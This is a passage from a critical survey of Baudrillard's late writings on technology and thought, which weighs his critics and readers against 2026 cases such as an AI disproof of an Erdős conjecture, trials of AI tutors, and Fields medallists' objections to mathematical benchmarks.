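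Making things more enigmatic would be a terrible rule for all thinking, since a patient with chest pain wants a clear explanation. Scientists also make the world more enigmatic without trying to. In the 1990s astronomers measured how fast the universe expands and found that the expansion was speeding up, which gave them a new mystery. Baudrillard says in *Impossible Exchange* that every truth gives off an even greater uncertainty. If so, he has much less to fear from verification, because the more people verify, the more they have to wonder about.

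Guillaume also quotes a passage he attributes to *Passwords*, about a single "sovereign hypothesis" that frees a thinker from all other ideas and from plurality. This is awkward in a book that condemns technology for reducing everything to one principle. Baudrillard may mean an idea that takes hold of one person rather than one everybody has to share. Guillaume adds that Baudrillard kept his own sovereign idea partly secret, which makes the passage harder to interpret.

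Baudrillard's slogan that artificial intelligence is the final solution to thinking has a bigger problem. If thought can't be exchanged for truth or reality, it has no use, so a machine that takes over all the useful thinking doesn't affect it. Baudrillard more or less accepts this in *Impossible Exchange*, a few pages after the slogan, when he suggests that technology now takes care of performance and so frees thought to be radically useless. The two claims are compatible only if they are about different things. Machines may finish off calculation and problem-solving as human jobs, while thought in his sense no longer has to be useful, which makes him less gloomy than the slogan alone suggests.

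In "The last word", Baudrillard declines to give a final conclusion. He says that he has come no closer to "some possible end-goal" and that his concepts have turned into one another in a spiral. This fits his remark in *Impossible Exchange* that a definitive meaning would be as intolerable as no meaning at all. But he ends by demanding that thought remain "humanist, concerned for the human" in a world that wants to cleanse everything and "exterminate death and negativity". Baldwin rightly says that these words don't fit the caricature of Baudrillard as celebrating the death of man.

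The closing words of *Passwords* leave open what Baudrillard means by the human. In a passage from *The Vital Illusion*, included in Coulter's selection, he describes cloning as a "heroic test" in which people make living beings as artificial as they can, and whatever nobody manages to clone or program deserves the name "human". He admits that nothing may pass. This is a risky way to care about people, because it makes their humanity depend on what engineers can't do, and it would leave a cloned child in a strange position. At the end of *Passwords* he asks for something simpler, since we can be concerned for someone without first proving that nobody could copy her.

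## Later restatements, critics and readers in the age of AI

Baudrillard declined to offer a final word in *Passwords*, and he kept revising his account of technology until shortly before he died in March 2007. The two most important revisions appear in a lecture he gave at York University in Toronto in November 2002, available in English as Baudrillard (2005), and in a French paper for a conference in Baku in April 2006.

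### Integral reality and mental unemployment

In Toronto he spoke about "integral reality", a phrase he had used in 1995 for a reality with nothing left outside it, and added a motive for creating it. People used to treat the world as a gift and gave something back through sacrifices or thanks to God. Now they believe there is nobody to thank, so they can't return the gift, and Baudrillard thinks they find this unbearable. They therefore replace the natural world with an artificial one "for which we do not have to account to anyone", much as a guest who could never afford to return a lavish dinner stops accepting invitations. Baudrillard concedes that the plan fails, because people then owe the artificial world to themselves and can't repay that debt either.

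This explains more than the perverse wish to vanish that he suggested in 1999. But the dinner guest has a host, whereas someone who believes nobody gave her the world has no obvious reason to feel indebted for it.

One of his examples is music that engineers compose and clean on a computer until it contains no accidents. He mentions a proposal to put noise back in so that it sounds more "musical". Producers do this today when they add the crackle of an old record. People can evidently notice what perfection has removed and restore some of it, so the process is less irreversible than he later claimed.

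Baudrillard describes the film *Minority Report*, in which the police arrest murderers before they have killed anyone. He says that digital models treat everything this way, so that the real "does not even have time to happen", and adds briefly that models of artificial intelligence anticipate thinking in the same way. In 2002 this was largely a figure of speech, but email programs now offer to finish a sentence while its writer is still working out what she thinks, and if she accepts the suggestion, she may never find out what she would have said.

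Baudrillard also claims that nobody can discover anything on the internet, because its users meet only "known elements" and every question already has an answer there. He confuses what somebody has put online with what the user already knows. Readers discover things in libraries every day, even though somebody has already written every book there.

Baudrillard is better on disbelief. He expected people surrounded by a technically perfect reality to start rejecting it wholesale, and to regard trials, wars and opinion polls as either faked or impossible to settle. People now dismiss genuine footage as computer-generated, much as he expected. But he overreaches when he extends the explanation to Holocaust denial, which began in the 1940s, decades before home computers.

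Baudrillard went further in Baku. In *Les exilés du dialogue*, Baudrillard (2006) reverses Marx's remark that philosophers had only interpreted the world and that the point was to change it. He says the world now changes anyway, and people urgently need to interpret the change so that it doesn't go on without them.

He then plays on *chômage technique*, the French term for sending workers home when a factory runs out of parts or a machine breaks down. He says people now suffer "mental and existential" unemployment because machines work so well that people have nothing left to do with their lives. In 1999 he thought machines removed the need to think. Now he says people have lost the job as well and are no longer even aware of it.

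Baudrillard's main example comes from the philosopher Günther Anders, who wrote about the shame people feel beside their own perfect machines. In Anders's telling, General MacArthur wanted to use the atomic bomb during the Korean War, but politicians took the decision away from him and gave it to computers, whose calculations of the political and economic benefit weighed against using it. Anders considered this surrender of the human will a worse catastrophe than the bomb would have been. Baudrillard agrees and calls it a capitulation of thought to "its technical double".

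Historians usually explain the decision by President Truman's fear of a wider war, and the people living under MacArthur's bombers are unlikely to have shared Anders's preference. But a more modest point in the story is sound. When officials let a machine decide, nobody has to answer for the decision, even if it is a good one. For example, a bank clerk who tells a customer that "the system" refused her loan doesn't have to defend the refusal, and she has nobody to argue with.

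Baudrillard ends by saying that the outcome is completely open, not that the machines have won. He thinks people can take only so much satisfaction, and that they rebel when they get too much, as they used to rebel when they got too little. He complains that economists still believe human appetite is endless, though they no longer believe natural resources are.

### An interview from 1985

Baudrillard had once doubted that people would want home terminals. In *Interview with Jean Baudrillard*, conducted on 10 January 1985, twelve years before *Paroxysm*, the American literary scholar Maniquis asked him about the Minitel. He replied that the military, scientists and perhaps children had a use for such terminals, but added, "Beyond that, I don't see any desire for it."

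Even then the evidence was mixed. Maniquis had just told Baudrillard about Strasbourg, where a newspaper had given away 5,000 terminals to test an electronic news service. Residents showed little interest until somebody hacked the system, and then thousands sent one another messages day and night. Baudrillard contrasted this with an experiment at Vélizy, near Paris, where people had soon become bored with their computers. He added that nobody could be sure what would happen in five years.

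Baudrillard was wrong about the demand for AI, which more than a billion people now use. In a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in sixteen countries, 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion (404 Media, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, November 2026).

His suspicion that much of the traffic would only test the connection, with messages that amount to "Oh, you're there" and "Yes, I'm here", has held up better. In the Gallup survey, people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, which fits his view that people can be connected without having much contact. But lonely people may also be more likely to use AI this way.

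### Borrowed science and missing opponents

The misjudgement of 1985 supports Merrin's complaint that Baudrillard had little firsthand knowledge of new media. Merrin adds that Baudrillard built his theory largely on television and had little to say about the companies that own the media. A more serious objection is to symbolic exchange, the standard by which Baudrillard judges a world of signs and models. The standard has to lie outside that world, and Merrin finds it hard to defend and "philosophically anachronistic".

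Merrin still defends Baudrillard, because he thinks Baudrillard wanted theory to be "both simulation and challenge" rather than a true description, which would only follow its object. The theorist exaggerates the logic of a system until it might turn against itself, and offers the result as a kind of gift that the world has to answer. Satire works in a similar way, so checking the figures in Jonathan Swift's proposal to eat the babies of the Irish poor would not refute it.

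But Swift's satire works because the poverty was real, and a challenge to the media likewise needs to get something right about them. Merrin seems to agree in practice, since he praises Baudrillard's account of live war coverage as a description. He calls it "easily recognisable" and says that the indifference of Western viewers bears it out.

In *Intellectual Impostures* (1998), the physicists Alan Sokal and Jean Bricmont accused several French thinkers of borrowing scientific terms without regard for their meaning. One statement they criticized was Baudrillard's claim that the space of the Gulf War had become non-Euclidean.

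The "fractal truth" of *Paroxysm* is open to the same charge. A fractal is a shape that shows similar detail at every scale, like an idealised coastline, which mathematicians can give a dimension between one and two. Baudrillard presumably had this in-between quality in mind when he applied the word to rumours that never become entirely true or entirely false. But a fractal's dimension can be exact, while nothing about such a rumour is. Three years later, in *Passwords*, he admits that he is "not sufficiently familiar" with fractals. Baldwin thinks this may be a reply, intended or not, to Sokal and Bricmont.

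The admission is honest and does little harm to his point about rumour, which never needed the geometry. But he kept using geometrical terms loosely. In the Baku paper he places world power in a "non-Euclidean space" where events are unpredictable and effects bear no proportion to their causes. Non-Euclidean geometry has nothing to do with either. The angles of a triangle on a globe add up to more than 180 degrees, and a navigator can calculate exactly how much more.

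Baldwin has a different regret about *Passwords*. Baudrillard doesn't engage with Slavoj Žižek and Alain Badiou, who were also investigating what Badiou called a "passion for the real", and he doesn't return to his old disputes with Michel Foucault, Gilles Deleuze, Jean-François Lyotard and Jacques Derrida. A short lexicon has little room for this, but these thinkers would have asked him for the steps he leaves out.

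In *Ontología sacrificial y teoría de la ilusión*, Herranz Andújar (2026) says that Baudrillard never revealed which debates he was taking part in, but that a careful reader can reconstruct them. He traces Baudrillard's two obsessions to Immanuel Kant, who described the contradictions that reason runs into and the illusions it can't help producing. Later philosophers tried to resolve the contradictions and correct the illusions, whereas Baudrillard lets opposites cancel each other and values illusion for its own sake. Herranz Andújar also quotes him as saying that it would be stupid to take the death of the real to mean that this table has stopped existing.

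This makes Baudrillard a more serious philosopher than a reader of Sokal and Bricmont would expect. But a commentator who has to fill in the debates Baudrillard leaves out may also be adding some arguments he did not make.

### Alignment as part of the perfect crime

Debrix's essay in Baudrillard Now applies *Passwords* to alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue human goals and respect human values. He argues that people have long wanted to reduce the world to something they can recognise and verify, and that they built machines to do this for them. Now they want to control the machines by giving them human moral rules. But the machines may apply these rules more perfectly than people do, without the flexibility that life in society requires. Debrix thinks people would then rely less on their own moral judgement, so alignment would continue Baudrillard's "perfect crime" by helping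 to finish off the human subject it was meant to protect.

A nurse might decide against telling a patient with dementia for the fifth time that day that her husband is dead, but a machine that perfectly followed a rule against deception would tell her every time.

That machine would be badly aligned, however. Debrix compares alignment to Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, but developers now train models largely on examples and on people's judgements of particular answers, partly because fixed rules handle context badly. A system that left the decision to the nurse would count as aligned too. His argument also implies that if the crime consists in removing everything foreign to human beings, an AI indifferent to human values would be a welcome exception, but few people would want one for that reason.

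Debrix regards warnings about human extinction, such as those of the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, as a kind of mourning for a human subject that was already disappearing. He expects most attempts at control to be pointless. Some of the people who give these warnings may be in mourning, but that doesn't affect whether the danger exists.

He then takes on the Korean-born German philosopher Byung-Chul Han, who holds that machines compute but do not think. Following Martin Heidegger, Han says the world grips human beings before they think about it. For example, someone walking into a room may sense a quarrel before she knows who is angry. Han believes a machine has no world to grip it. It finds correlations among the facts people give it and "cannot provide new facts". He mainly fears that people will adapt their thinking to the machine and become mechanical themselves.

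Debrix replies that systems such as ChatGPT already write essays, poems and bedtime stories that did not exist before, and adjust them to the reader. He calls the question of whether any real feeling lies behind them "probably unanswerable", and adds that one could say the same of many human beings. His reply addresses Han's point about novelty but not the one about being gripped, since a new bedtime story doesn't show that anything moved its author. Baudrillard is also an awkward ally for Debrix, because he wrote in 1995 that the computer masters only calculation, which is closer to Han's view.

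Baudrillard's biographers, writing in The Conversation in November 2025, say that the danger comes from people's desire to cede reality to machines, and mention users who consult a chatbot as an oracle or fall in love with one. But if a company designs a chatbot to keep lonely people talking, the company is also part of the problem. The biographers also suggest that Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated actress, may have contradicted Baudrillard's view that machines can't enjoy anything, because a post in her name claims "very real emotions". They are presumably joking, as a publicist could have written the post.

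Herranz Andújar, who blames neither users nor companies, argues that a society which ignores the return of opposites will suffer it in perverse forms, such as ecological collapse, falling birth rates and humanity's planned obsolescence through AI. These have very different causes, and a principle that explains them all equally well would not help anyone prevent any of them. Quelhas Freire's *Simulating Subjectivity* (2024) has a more practical aim and applies Baudrillard's concepts to unpaid labour and large language models. He complains that writers on new technology often mention Baudrillard but that studies of AI make little productive use of him.

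### Three claims and some cases from 2026

Baudrillard and his readers tend to treat three claims as one: that machines offer only the spectacle of thought, that people hand their thinking over to machines, and that completed thinking abolishes thought. None of these writers discusses the cases below, so the comparisons are this report's own. Debrix offers a diagnosis and the biographers speak of predictions, both of which can be wrong, though Merrin might object that a challenge needs no testing.

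In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős had made in 1946. Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points on a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Four points at the corners of a unit square give four such pairs, but two unit-sided equilateral triangles that share a side give five. For large numbers of points, Erdős thought that no arrangement could give many more such pairs than a carefully chosen grid. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (The Decoder, May 2026).

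These nine had to check the reasoning, whereas an audience can enjoy a conjuring trick without knowing how it works. The result was also a new fact that nobody had given the machine. So the machine offered more than a spectacle, unless thought must include something else, such as Han's grip of the world or the pleasure that Baudrillard denied to machines. Perhaps it must, but then the claim that machines offer only a spectacle has no bearing on what they can work out. Baudrillard also wanted thought to make the world less intelligible, which slightly favours the machine, since mathematicians now have to explain a plane that is stranger than Erdős supposed.

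Three randomised trials of AI tutors bear on whether people hand their thinking over in practice, and their results differ. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone...* (Google DeepMind, June 2026) found that eight weeks of teacher-led work with the company's Gemini tutor raised maths scores by 0.26 standard deviations, which is more than a year of typical progress. A gain of that size would move a pupil in the middle of a group of a hundred up about ten places. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring...* (Liu and colleagues, October 2026) found that access to a tutor at an American university lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations among sections of the same course. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, August 2026) found that in eighteen Tennessee middle schools, the Khan Academy program with an AI tutor produced small gains, much like its gains without one,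 and that pupils seldom used the tutor.

The university result is what Baudrillard would expect if students let the tutor do their work, although lower grades don't prove that they did. The Sierra Leone result counts against any general law, even allowing for Google's testing its own product. Teachers led the work there, which may have kept the pupils thinking, but the trials also differed in age group, country and subject, so we can't tell why the results differed. The Tennessee pupils resemble the bored residents of Vélizy. They had a thinking machine and mostly left it alone, which is odd if people long to be relieved of thought, though a pupil who wants to avoid thinking may also want to avoid a tutor.

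The claim that completed thinking abolishes thought has found some unlikely support. On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, including Terence Tao, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a statement against the way AI companies use famous problems as a benchmark. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but hold that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding, and that the companies' push is harming mathematics.

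This is very close to the argument Baudrillard repeats in *Paroxysm*, that a society achieves its goal more and more fully and loses what it wanted the goal for. A student who would have spent three years on Erdős's conjecture, and learned a great deal of geometry on the way, has less reason to start once the answer is in print.

But the medallists' distinction also blocks Baudrillard's conclusion. If solving a problem differs from understanding it, a machine could solve every open problem and people would still have to understand the solutions. The medallists describe a harm that comes from a badly chosen target, which companies can change, while Baudrillard describes a destiny, which no petition could change. They would also be uneasy allies for him because they want mathematics to make things clearer.

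Debrix ends his essay with a possibility that fits their worry better than abolition does. In a story by Ted Chiang, enhanced "metahumans" have taken over science, and most human scientists spend their careers interpreting discoveries they can't fully follow. Debrix finds this more daunting than the disappearance of the human subject, and perhaps more likely. The scientists in the story still think, but unlike the nine mathematicians who verified the disproof of Erdős's conjecture, they can no longer check the results they write about.
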